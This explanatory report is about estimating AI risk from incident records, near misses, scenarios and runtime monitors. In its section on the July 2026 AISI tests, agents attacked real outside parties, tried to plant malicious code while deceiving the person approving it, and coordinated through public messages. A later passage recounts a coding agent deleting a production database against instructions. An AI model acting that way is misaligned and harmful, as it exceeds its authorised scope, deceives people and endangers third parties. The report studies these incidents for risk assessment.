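California requires companies that test driverless cars on its public roads to report every collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues used these reports to check how much the AI Incident Database shows about driverless cars. Their sample from the database was 75 driverless-car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. Reports of these incidents appeared an average of 170 days after the event.

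They assigned each month to one of six phases adapted from public health, ranging from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The phase depends on how the month's risk compares with the average and whether it is rising. They did this once with the database and once with the state's collision reports, then compared the results from January 2019 onward.

The two records gave the same phase in only 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect:

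(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Some of the disagreement was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 54% of the months, while the state had at least one collision every month. (Abraham and colleagues count 85 months, although their dates span only 74.) But the two series were also only weakly correlated, at 0.12. Allowing for late reporting raised the correlation only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. The database matched two of the five abrupt changes in the collision reports.

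The records also cover different events. A company must report a scraped bumper in California, while the database may contain a fatal crash in Arizona or one involving a Tesla that a human was supervising. The comparison shows that an analyst with only the database's entries could not have worked out how collisions on California's roads were changing, but it does not prove that those entries are wrong.

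Mileage data allow an incident rate to be calculated. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the cars drove more, so incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues attribute the incidents to wider deployment rather than worsening safety. The data are consistent with that, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the rate may not have changed.

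Abraham and colleagues think that experts could do better than the statistical model by reading the incident reports in context. To demonstrate this, they used the database to identify three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in 2023. The exercise shows that the entries contain information about which companies were driving where, but it is a weak test of risk assessment because the researchers already knew the history. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, which a risk assessment should check.

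Exposure has since grown much faster. Mengesha and colleagues cite Waymo's announcements that it had driven 100 million fully autonomous miles by July 2025 and more than 200 million by February 2026. If its crash rate per mile had stayed the same, its total crashes would also have doubled in those seven months. The collision data that Abraham and colleagues used end in February 2025, so they cannot show whether the total doubled.

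Waymo's total mileage is approaching the 275 million miles in the RAND Corporation's calculation. However, that figure assumes no fatalities and a constant failure rate, and Waymo's cars have changed over those miles. For most other kinds of AI, nobody outside the company could begin such a calculation. A chatbot's developer knows how many conversations the chatbot handles, but no law requires the company to publish that number with a count of failures.

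### A change point in deepfake incidents

Deepfakes have no equivalent of California's collision reports. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. As a substitute for exposure, they used the number of stars on eight deepfake projects on the software site GitHub, giving older stars less weight. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to measure public attention.

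After these adjustments, the data show a change point in March 2022. Estimated risk was below its average for the five years before that date and above it for the next 43 months. The raw counts did not surge until 2023, so the adjustments made the apparent turning point about a year earlier. Varying the model's main settings produced the same change point.

The two substitutes may be inaccurate despite that consistency. GitHub stars measure a project's popularity with programmers, but a criminal can make thousands of deepfakes with a commercial app that has no stars. If stars understate how quickly use grew, wider use will appear in the model as higher risk. Abraham and colleagues link the change point to the release of the face-swapping programs Roop and FaceFusion, but both appeared on GitHub in 2023, which fits the surge in the raw counts better than it fits the change point.

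The phase assigned to a risk is also open to dispute. Under Abraham and colleagues' six-phase rules, deepfakes since March 2022 count as "endemic and mitigated", but the main analysis labels the same period "endemic unmitigated" because nobody has shown that any intervention reduced the risk. A policymaker might respond very differently to those two labels. Abraham and colleagues call the phases a diagnostic input for experts.

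The researchers also considered fitting Hawkes models to the incident data but decided the data were too sparse for reliable results. The Poisson model did not fit, since it assumes that the variance equals the mean, and the variance of the series they analysed was 12 to 14 times the mean. Changes in exposure, press attention and the failure rate could all produce such variation, so more incidents of the same quality would be of limited help.

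### Who has to report incidents

Laws could make incidents more likely to be reported, at least when the harm is serious. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act considers a systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in medical devices or recruitment, to report serious incidents to national authorities. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In practice, this appears to delay most reports under Article 73.

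California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require incident reports from only a handful of frontier developers, and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with mandatory reporting specific to AI as of May 2026.

| Law | Who reports | Status in late 2026 | Are individual reports public? |
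|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force | No requirement to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Rules for these systems postponed | No requirement to publish |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | In force | No requirement to publish |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | From January 2027 | No requirement to publish |

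These laws may help regulators investigate particular incidents, but they will not give outsiders the data to estimate a failure rate. Mengesha and colleagues point out that even within the EU, reports go to different authorities, and nobody is required to combine them. The definition of a serious incident also excludes many harms. The agent service's three unauthorised actions would probably not qualify under any of the four provisions unless at least one action did serious damage.

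Companies have a strong reason not to publish more than the law requires. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that a company that documents how its AI caused harm also produces evidence for anyone who sues it. In March 2026, a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were awaiting the outcome. If more such cases succeed, companies may disclose fewer failures even as the courts and the press pay more attention to those failures.

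Most companies keep records that could serve a similar purpose, such as user complaints and bug reports. McGregor advises them to have lawyers turn lessons from internal incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That might make products safer, but it would not give outside analysts any more data.

McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, because the software industry has shared information about vulnerabilities for decades. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define types of AI incident and prepare for federal reporting. To support a risk estimate, a reporting system would also have to collect the total number of tasks, conversations or miles over which the incidents occurred.

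## Estimating catastrophes that have not happened from near misses

Even a register of every incident and every task would have no entry for a catastrophe that has not happened. The rule of three gives an upper limit in such cases, but the limit is far too loose when a single event would be intolerable. Engineers therefore count near misses, which are failures that could have led to serious harm but did not, and estimate how likely each kind was to end in disaster. They call this precursor analysis:

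expected disasters per year = Σ (near misses of one kind per year × chance that one of them becomes a disaster)

The expected number of disasters a year is found by multiplying the yearly rate of each kind of near miss by its chance of becoming a disaster, then adding the results. If an operator has four near misses of one kind a year, and each has a 1% chance of becoming a disaster, it should expect 0.04 disasters a year, or a 3.9% chance of at least one. A more dangerous kind that occurs once in ten years and ends in disaster 30% of the time would add another 0.03 and raise the chance to 6.8%, even though most years' logs would contain no examples of it.

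The operator can estimate the rate of near misses from its own log. If the log shows twenty in five years, the rate is between about 2.4 and 6.2 a year, with 95% confidence. The probability that a near miss becomes a disaster is much harder to estimate, because twenty harmless near misses rule out only probabilities above about 14%. At four near misses a year, the annual chance of a disaster is 0.4% if that probability is 0.1%, and 33% if it is 10%.

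### The US nuclear regulator's programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has analysed precursors since 1979. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports that the NRC set up the programme shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, a year after an expert committee recommended it. The law already required nuclear plants to report every failure of a safety function, and the NRC had inspectors at each plant. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute", which nobody could claim of AI incident reporting.

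NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method. Each plant has a computer model of the sequences of failures that could damage its reactor core. Analysts mark the failed equipment in the model, allow for repairs the operators could have made in time, and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. For an event such as a power cut, the result is the chance of core damage given that event. For a hidden fault, such as one that disabled an emergency generator for three months, the result is the extra chance of core damage over those months.

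A hidden fault at a nuclear plant counts as a precursor if it raises the estimated chance of core damage by at least one in a million, and some events have a higher threshold. In 1985, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its main supply of feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor. The operators then cut off the emergency supply by mistake, and a relief valve failed to close properly. Analysts put the chance of core damage at 1%.

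Most reports describe less serious events. Plants filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), and a first screening removed 141. Analysts found nine precursors among the other 24, and an inspection found a tenth, for which no plant had filed such a report.

*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) shows how to turn these results into a rate by adding up the conversion chances of all observed precursors and dividing by the reactor-years of operation. The NRC's programme estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per thousand reactor-years using precursors from 1969 to 1979, and 0.16 using those from 1980 and 1981. Precursors were at least as frequent in the later period but less dangerous, which Sattison attributes to more reliable systems, added protection and fewer simultaneous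 failures.

The total risk can depend on very few events. American plants had 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the lowest ten-year count in the programme's history. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Two fewer precursors could therefore leave the total almost unchanged or cut it by nearly two thirds, depending on which two were missing.

### Why the conversion chance is the weak part

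A conversion chance is only as accurate as the model used to calculate it. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models did not capture 30% of the precursors in the United States between 2000 and 2010. Other events are left out of the calculation entirely. In 1990, analysts calculated probabilities for 28 precursors and set aside 53 other potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or the reports lacked information. Without probabilities, those 53 events added nothing to the sum, however dangerous they were.

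Even when an event ends in disaster, that outcome may not have been certain. The NRC gave Three Mile Island a probability of 1 because the core was damaged. Wheatley and colleagues object that the stuck valve at the centre of the accident might have closed, so the same circumstances would not always have led to core damage. A probability of 1 therefore overstates the risk.

The models also changed. The first analysts used one generic set of accident sequences for each of the two American reactor designs, but by 1994 the programme had 75 models of individual plants. Sattison concludes that the programme's reports cannot be used to measure overall trends. Wheatley and colleagues nevertheless find a hundredfold fall in the estimated rate of core damage since Three Mile Island. Some of that fall is real, because plants added safety systems, but its estimated size depends on comparing probabilities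 from different generations of models.

Nuclear analysts can compare estimates based on near misses with the record of actual meltdowns. Wheatley and colleagues count five core-damage accidents at commercial plants in about 15,000 reactor-years, or 3.3 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a 95% interval from one to ten per 10,000. Their precursor estimate for recent American plants is below one per 10,000. The comparison is crude because the worldwide figure includes older and different reactors, but it would probably reveal an estimate that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. Analysts have no similar check on estimates of the chance that a misbehaving AI agent causes a catastrophe.

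### Do near misses make a system look safer?

People can take a near miss as a warning or as proof that the safeguards work. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, 2008) tested which reading they prefer. Participants judged a manager who had skipped checks on an unmanned spacecraft. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and in a third escaped ruin from a flaw only by luck. The manager made the same decisions in all three, yet participants rated the manager in the near miss much more like the one whose mission succeeded than the one whose mission failed.

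In another of their experiments, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm that might damage it. Everyone was given the same probability of damage, but those who learned that earlier drives in such weather had ended without damage were more willing to drive on. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses lower the risk people feel, even when the stated probability stays the same.

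Taking comfort from a harmless near miss isn't always a mistake. It raises the estimated rate of near misses and lowers the estimated conversion chance, and the net effect depends on which of the two the operator knew less about. Suppose the rate has a gamma prior of shape a, and the conversion chance has a beta prior worth m earlier near misses. The first harmless near miss then multiplies the estimated rate of disasters by

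(1 + 1/a) / (1 + 1/m)

If a is 1 and m is 100, the estimate nearly doubles, because the operator had a good idea of how often near misses turn into disasters but not of how often near misses happen. If a is 100 and m is 2, the estimate falls by a third. If a equals m, the estimate doesn't change.

The rover experiment resembles the case with a large m, because participants already knew the probability of damage and a lucky escape gave them little reason to lower it. An AI operator is more likely to have a small m, so a harmless incident can be evidence that the safeguards work, provided that they prevented the harm and will work again. If luck prevented it, or a person who happened to be paying attention, the evidence applies only while the same luck or attention is available.

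### The agent tests of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had such an incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a security challenge, as part of a comparison of two simulated computer networks. In ten of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet, and AISI catalogued 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it.

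Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The same events produce very different rates.

| What the analyst counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions per run | 19 / 122 | 0.16 |
| Runs with at least one | 10 / 122 | 8% |
| Runs of Mythos 5 with at least one | 9 / 43 | 21% |
| Runs of GPT-5.6 Sol with at least one | 1 / 35 | 3% |
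| Runs of the other five models with at least one | 0 / 44 | 0% |
| Models with at least one | 2 / 7 | 29% |

The 19 actions were not independent, because most belonged to a single sustained line of activity by one agent. Counting each as a near miss therefore exaggerates the number of separate opportunities for harm. If an analyst assumed a 1% probability that a near miss becomes a disaster, the expected number of disasters would be 0.19 when counting actions, 0.10 when counting runs, and about 0.01 if nearly everything belonged to one attempt. To keep the choice of unit from distorting the estimate, the analyst must adjust the probability to match the unit, because a sustained attempt has more opportunities to succeed than a single action.

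The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. Such a documented route of contagion is rare in incident data. A number of runs also shared a cause, a badly configured prompt that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. AISI does not think the prompt explains everything, because some agents acted the same way when they had the instructions they needed.

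If the runs were independent, a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The runs are linked, so the true figure is higher. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, but this does not show that they were safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. If they had shared its 3% rate, they would have had more than a one in four chance of the same result.

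Completing a precursor analysis would require estimating how close the agents came to doing serious harm. AISI found no real-world harm from the incidents. A human reviewer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI describes the margin as narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Nobody has data on how often a reviewer in that position would approve the code, and AISI gives no estimate.

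A second testing organisation disclosed similar incidents on the day AISI published its findings, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In some of the incidents the two organisations disclosed, models succeeded in compromising outside systems. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, so its count could rise even if agents behave no worse.

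### From test conditions to ordinary use

None of these rates applies directly to public use of the models. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse. The task was hard, and nobody had told the agents to avoid real people. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It also doesn't know how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

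The missing number is how often ordinary work resembles the test. If one task in 100,000 did, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of this kind on those tasks at the same 21% rate as in AISI's test, about two tasks per million would include one. If only one task in ten million did, the rate would be about two per 100 million. Running the test again would not narrow this range, because both calculations already use the same 21%.

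Ordinary use could also be more dangerous in that the behaviour might go unnoticed for longer. AISI's security team stopped every run within an hour of an alert, but that alert came from general monitoring of data transfers, three days after the behaviour began. A company without such monitoring might not have noticed at all, which would have given the agent more time to try other approaches.

### How testers and developers revised their judgments

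AISI says it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. It also intends to have METR review the incident independently.

Developers publish their own assessments. Anthropic's system cards report on the abilities and risks of its models, including alignment risk, which is the risk that a model does harm by acting against its developer's intentions. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The test incidents became public between the two cards, but the timing does not show that they caused the higher rating.

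The two ratings are also for different models. Opus 5.5 could deserve a higher rating because it behaved worse in tests, or because it is more capable and the same bad tendency could do more damage. The September rating would imply that July's was too low only if Anthropic had changed its mind about evidence that applied equally to both models. Rating Opus 5 again by the September standards would show whether the rating rose because the newer model is riskier or because Anthropic's assessment became stricter.

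It is also hard to tell how large the change was. The NRC's ratings are colours, but each has a numerical range. "White", for example, means that a fault increased the probability of core damage by between one in a million and one in 100,000. Without such a range, a reader can rank "very low" below "low" but cannot use either in a calculation. Touzet and colleagues make a related complaint about published AI assessments, which mostly measure what models can do. They regard a capability score as an input to a risk model, since it does not give the probability or severity of harm.

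### Why incident counts reveal little about the worst outcomes

Even a good estimate of how often incidents happen leaves open how bad they can get. Suppose an industry has 100 incidents a year that cost at least $10,000 each, and the chance that an incident costs more than x is

(x / $10,000)^(−α)

This curve fitted the costs of nuclear accidents. The table shows how often the industry should expect an incident costing more than $10 billion, a million times the threshold.

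| α | Expected incidents above $10 billion |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | one in 40 years |
| 0.8 | one in 630 years |
| 1.0 | one in 10,000 years |
| 1.2 | one in 160,000 years |

Doubling the number of incidents would halve each of these periods. Lowering α from 1.2 to 0.8 shortens the period by a factor of 250, and a year's data could not rule out a change that large. With 100 incidents of accurately known cost and a best estimate of 1.0, the 95% interval for α would run from about 0.8 to 1.2.

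The calculation also assumes that one curve describes everything from a $10,000 mistake to a $10 billion disaster. But a catastrophe could happen in a way that has no smaller version, in which case minor incidents contain no information about it. The AISI cases cannot help estimate α, because they caused no harm that anyone could put a dollar value on.

### Adding imagined events to the record

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that AI risk analysts face a more basic difficulty, which is that they cannot list the events whose probabilities they want to estimate. They use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. To get beyond it, they borrow a method from terrorism insurance, in which the US government sends insurers a detailed description of a hypothetical attack, down to the street corner and the wind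 direction, and asks how much it would cost them.

In their version, one group writes detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers combine the results. The groups then repeat the process. Each round moves some events from "unimagined" to "imagined but not observed". A third category covers events that have occurred.

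The simplest mathematical form is the compound Poisson process, a standard insurance model:

total loss by time t = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

N is the number of events by time t and follows a Poisson process. Each Z is the loss from one event, drawn independently from the same distribution. The expected loss per year is the yearly rate of events multiplied by the average loss. Carpenter and colleagues later present a more general model, but this one is enough to show what the scenarios contribute.

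Suppose AI agents cause ten recorded incidents a year that cost $1 million each on average. An analyst who uses only the record expects to lose $10 million a year. The scenario writers then describe an attack on a payment network. The underwriters estimate that it would cost $50 billion and has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year. That scenario adds $100 million to the expected annual loss, ten times as much as the recorded incidents. If the underwriters had chosen 1 in 5,000, it would have added $10 million.

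The answer therefore depends mainly on a number that, like the conversion chance, no record can confirm. But the scenario process has fewer facts to work with. A precursor analyst starts from an event that happened and asks what else would have had to go wrong, while an underwriter must also judge whether the first step would ever happen.

Detail can distort that judgment. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often rate a specific story as more probable than a general one that includes it, although it cannot be. Carpenter and colleagues think that detail can also have the opposite effect, because spelling out every step and every possible countermeasure limits how probable an implausible story can seem. Keeping the writers and the underwriters separate should help, since the people who price a scenario then have no stake in whether others believe it. Overlapping scenarios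 are a separate problem, because summing them counts the shared part twice.

This model is memoryless, like any Poisson process, so past failures can affect the estimate only when the underwriters change their numbers. For instance, they might respond to the AISI tests by raising the probability of every scenario in which an agent deceives a stranger to finish a task.

### Hazards set by judgment

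Some models use neither the record nor the scenarios. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies a rule that would cap the monthly chance of irreversibly losing control of AI. The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that this period would last 18 months at full speed. In a worked example, it put the probability of catastrophe during the period at 75%.

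Gan converts that probability to a total hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39, an average of 7.7% a month. The monthly cap is close to 1%. Without further safety research, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the cap, so research has to halve it 5.8 times. That would take at least 17.2 months with all of the developer's computing power, and the developer has 30 months in total before a rival catches up. One of the policies that Gan examines lowers the probability of catastrophe to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

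Gan states that these inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not estimates from data. The calculation uses no incidents, so an incident could change the result only if someone revised the judgments. The model can still show which judgments matter most. If every hazard in it were scaled down so that the full-speed probability was 20% instead of 75%, the final model would be about nine times over the cap, and the research would take about nine months instead of 17. People who disagree widely about the danger would therefore disagree less about the time needed, as long as they assume the same speed of safety research. Nobody has measured that speed, and Gan's paper is about that uncertainty.

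A judged hazard could be updated as months pass without a catastrophe. For simplicity, we can assume that the true hazard is constant and treat 7.7% a month as the mean of a gamma prior with shape 1 and rate 13 months. Six months without a catastrophe would then lower the estimate to 1/19, or 5.3% a month. This update treats survival as evidence of safety, and philosophers disagree about whether survivors are justified in making that inference.

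### Do survivors see too few catastrophes?

*Anthropic Shadow*, a 2010 paper by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines natural threats such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Nobody can find a catastrophe in their own past that would have prevented them from existing. The paper argues that the historical record therefore understates the risk of such catastrophes, especially the deadliest ones.

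Suppose a catastrophe strikes a planet with probability P in some period, and its inhabitants survive with probability Q. Among the planets that still have observers, the proportion with a catastrophe in their past is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). The true probability exceeds this by a factor of

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

Suppose 1,000 planets each face a catastrophe with probability P = 50%, and life survives it with probability Q = 10%. The catastrophe strikes 500 planets, and life survives on 50 of them. That leaves 550 planets with observers, of which only 9% have a catastrophe in their records. Observers who relied on that frequency would underestimate the risk by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit.

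In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) accepts that some histories are unobservable but denies that this biases estimates based on the historical record. One reason to doubt the bias is that the example above gives every planet the same risk, whereas people consult their history because they don't know how risky their planet is.

Suppose instead that there are 1,000 dangerous planets, with P at 50%, and 1,000 safe ones, with P at 1%. Then 500 of the dangerous planets and 990 of the safe ones have no catastrophe, so 66% of the observers with a clean record live on safe planets. An observer who started at even odds and updated on the clean record in the ordinary way would reach the same 66% probability of living on a safe planet.

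Suppose the observer tries to correct for the shadow by asking how likely a clean record is given survival. That probability is 91% on a dangerous planet and 99.9% on a safe one, so the record seems to be weak evidence, and the observer puts the chance that the planet is safe at only 52%. This is too low because it ignores the observer's survival, which is also more likely on a safe planet. Including survival brings the estimate back to 66%.

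A defender of the shadow can reply that survival shouldn't count as evidence, because nobody could have observed the alternative. On that view, someone who already knows that they exist should start from even odds, and 52% is the right answer. More geological data would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what a person can infer from their own existence.

The dispute matters much less for near misses that are very unlikely to kill everyone. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, Q is 99%, and the factor cannot exceed about 1.01. A recorded rate of four near misses a year would be too low by at most 1%, while the estimate of the conversion chance could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

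## Systems that revise risk estimates while an AI is running

Software can recalculate a risk estimate after every task and use it to decide how much freedom an AI should have. After each event (a failure, a user's complaint, or another hour without either), these systems update the estimate and compare it with a limit. They restrict the AI if the estimate is too high, perhaps by blocking some of its actions or requiring a person to approve them, and restore its freedom if the estimate falls far enough.

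### Limits on a bound instead of an average

Suppose the agent company lets its service act without human approval only while the failure rate is below three per million tasks. The table uses the company's usual prior of one failure in a million tasks. The true failure rate has only a 5% chance of exceeding the upper bound.

| Moment | Average estimate (failures per million tasks) | 95% upper bound |
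|---|---|---|
| Just before the first failure | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Just after it | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Just after the second failure | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Just after the third failure | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| End of month 10 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

The company would never have restricted the service if the limit had applied to the average, but it would have done so at the second failure if the limit had applied to the upper bound.

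The average doesn't show how much evidence supports it. An operator whose prior and log totaled 40 failures in 20 million tasks would have the same average as the company at month 10, but an upper bound of 2.5. That operator could reasonably leave its service unrestricted. The company would need about 580,000 more tasks without a failure, or nearly six months' work, to bring its upper bound down to three.

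### Guardrail rules learned from complaints

A guardrail is a program that allows or refuses each action an agent proposes. A general-purpose guardrail lacks the privacy rules of a particular workplace. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich et al., 2026) describes a way to improve a guardrail using its users' reports of mistakes, without retraining it. At the end of each day, a larger model turns the reported mistakes into at most three general rules in plain language. For example, one rule is that even people in confidential jobs may share public information. Each rule recommends allowing or refusing an action, and is stored with counts of the reports that support and contradict it.

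The guardrail uses a general rule only if a lower bound on the rule's accuracy is at least 0.55. With s supporting and c contradicting reports, the accuracy has a beta posterior with parameters 1 + s and 1 + c, and the bound is the value that the accuracy has a 95% chance of exceeding. If no report contradicts the rule, the bound is

0.05^(1/(s + 1))

A rule scores 0.22 with one supporting report, 0.549 with four and 0.61 with five, so it needs five to pass the threshold. With one contradiction, it needs about seven. A threshold on plain accuracy would treat a rule with one supporting report the same as a rule with 50, as long as neither had any contradictions.

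General rules work badly when similar cases need different answers. For example, colleagues may share information for routine coordination, but they may not share a client's insurance details without a clear need. LiSA adds narrower rules for such cases and shows them to the guardrail without applying the threshold. If no rule applies, the guardrail decides as it did before.

Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use on three benchmarks, two about privacy and one about harmful requests to agents. The table gives average scores on separate test cases. A perfect score is 1, and the "allow" and "refuse" cases count equally.

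| Guardrail | All reports correct | 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| General rules only, no threshold | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA without the threshold | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| LiSA with a threshold on plain accuracy | not reported | 0.883 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

The threshold makes almost no difference when every report is correct, but it preserves much of the benefit of learning when a fifth of them are wrong. The lower bound's advantage over plain accuracy is only slightly larger than the variation between repeated runs.

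The simulation was easier for the guardrail than real use would be. The guardrail received a report on every mistake it made, whereas a real user might never notice that the guardrail had let an agent leak a document. The wrong reports in the simulation were also independent of one another. In real use, five colleagues who all misunderstand the same privacy policy could file enough wrong reports to push a bad rule past the threshold.

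The counts also overstate the evidence. When the system creates a rule, it counts every report from that day with a matching label as support, even if the report concerns something else. Six complaints that the guardrail should have refused something, with none in the other direction, would put every new refusal rule into use at once. The formal guarantee is also weak, since at the default threshold it only limits the expected error of a rule in use to 50%, and it holds only if the counts meet the beta model's assumptions.

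### When subtracting uncertainty is not cautious

LiSA's lower bound is cautious because it applies to accuracy, where a low value counts against a rule. Mi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Darwinian Memory*, subtract uncertainty from a failure probability, which has the opposite effect. Their system helps agents operate phone apps by storing sequences of actions that worked, so that an agent can replay them later. For a plan with F failures and S successes, the estimated failure probability is

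μ = (F + M × g) / (F + S + M)

Here g is the failure rate across all plans, and M sets how strongly the estimate is pulled towards g. This is the beta-binomial estimate with a prior equivalent to M earlier attempts. The risk score is μ minus one standard deviation of the posterior. If the score is above a limit, the agent ignores the stored actions and works out new ones.

Suppose that 30% of all plans fail and M is 4. The last column adds the standard deviation instead of subtracting it.

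| Plan | Estimated failure probability | Standard deviation | Score used | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never tried | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 30 failures in 100 attempts | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

With a limit of 0.2, the agent could use the untried plan but not the one with a long record, although both have the same estimated failure probability. The score therefore favours plans the system has the least data on.

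Mi and colleagues subtract the uncertainty to give new plans a chance to build a record. That makes sense when a failure wastes a few minutes in a phone simulator, but it would be a bad rule for an agent that can do lasting damage. Yan and colleagues recount, for example, that in July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes.

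On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 apps, the memory system raised the success rate of agents built on the model Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 41.0% to 66.4%. Agents built on three other models gained 12 to 19 percentage points. These figures measure completed tasks, not avoided harm. None of the reported variants changed the sign of the uncertainty term.

The limit tightens when more plans are failing. With a fixed limit, the success rate was 36.6%, which Mi and colleagues attribute partly to early failures that permanently blocked good plans. But each of the four versions with one part removed or simplified did worse than the agent with no memory, so it is hard to credit the improvement to any single part.

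### Inferring hidden sources of risk

LiSA and Darwinian Memory both rely on a person or program to label each outcome. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a monitor that would work without a risk label at every step. It would also estimate separately how much of the risk comes from an AI system's data, hardware and model. The monitor represents each of these sources with a hidden state that changes slowly, and the current interaction with another state that changes faster.

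At every step, the monitor predicts the next interaction, then measures how surprising the actual one is by taking the negative logarithm of the probability it had assigned to it. It then updates the hidden states, converts the three slow ones into ratings between 0 and 1, and chooses a restriction if a rating is too high. It might cut off an unreliable data source, reduce the available computing power or switch to a safer model. Surprise alone doesn't trigger a restriction, because an unexpected action can be harmless, and the monitor may assign a high probability to a harmful one.

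Banerjee and Raju state eight assumptions. The monitor can observe every input and action, but it cannot access the system's internals or observe the three risks directly. The risks change more slowly than the interaction. The monitor can restrict the data, hardware or model, and these restrictions influence the system's actions without dictating them. Each source has a risk budget, and the system keeps running while the monitor works.

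The safety guarantees require more than this. Suppose an operator wants a 97% chance that all three risks will stay within budget for the next ten steps. If it divides the remaining 3% equally among the three risks and ten steps, the estimated chance of exceeding any one budget at any one step must be at most 0.1%, minus an allowance for error in that estimate. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that operators would have to show that the estimates are this accurate for each system. It is hard to see how operators could do so, since the true risks are assumed to be unobservable.

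The monitor must also be able to tell the sources apart. A wrong answer caused by bad data may look the same from outside as one caused by a bad model. In the most favourable case, only one source shifts and each source affects the observations differently. Even then, if the shift is as large as the noise, the monitor needs 40 independent observations to choose between two possible sources with 95% confidence, according to Banerjee and Raju's formula. Successive actions by the same agent are rarely independent, so the real number would usually be higher.

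Banerjee and Raju support CENTRY with 28 theorems and an illustrative example. None of the seven contributions they list is an experiment. The theorems hold only under their stated conditions, and they don't show that any AI system in use meets those conditions.

### Deciding when a human takes over

Yan and colleagues found that recent incidents in their coding-agent logs helped to predict later ones, so they designed a policy that decides when a human should take a project over from an AI and when the AI should have it back. The policy keeps 20 counts for each of two types of incident. Each incident adds 1 to all the counts for its type, which then fade at different speeds. The policy uses these 40 numbers as a record of recent incidents, along with the time, the quality of the project, the total number of incidents and who is in control.

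While a human is in control, the policy sets how much effort goes into checking the AI's work. In either mode, the policy also sets the rate of switching to the other, but the exact moment of a switch is random. At a rate of two switches an hour, for example, the average wait is 30 minutes, and there is a 39% chance of a switch within 15 minutes. Yan and colleagues therefore note that a critical incident may need a separate emergency override.

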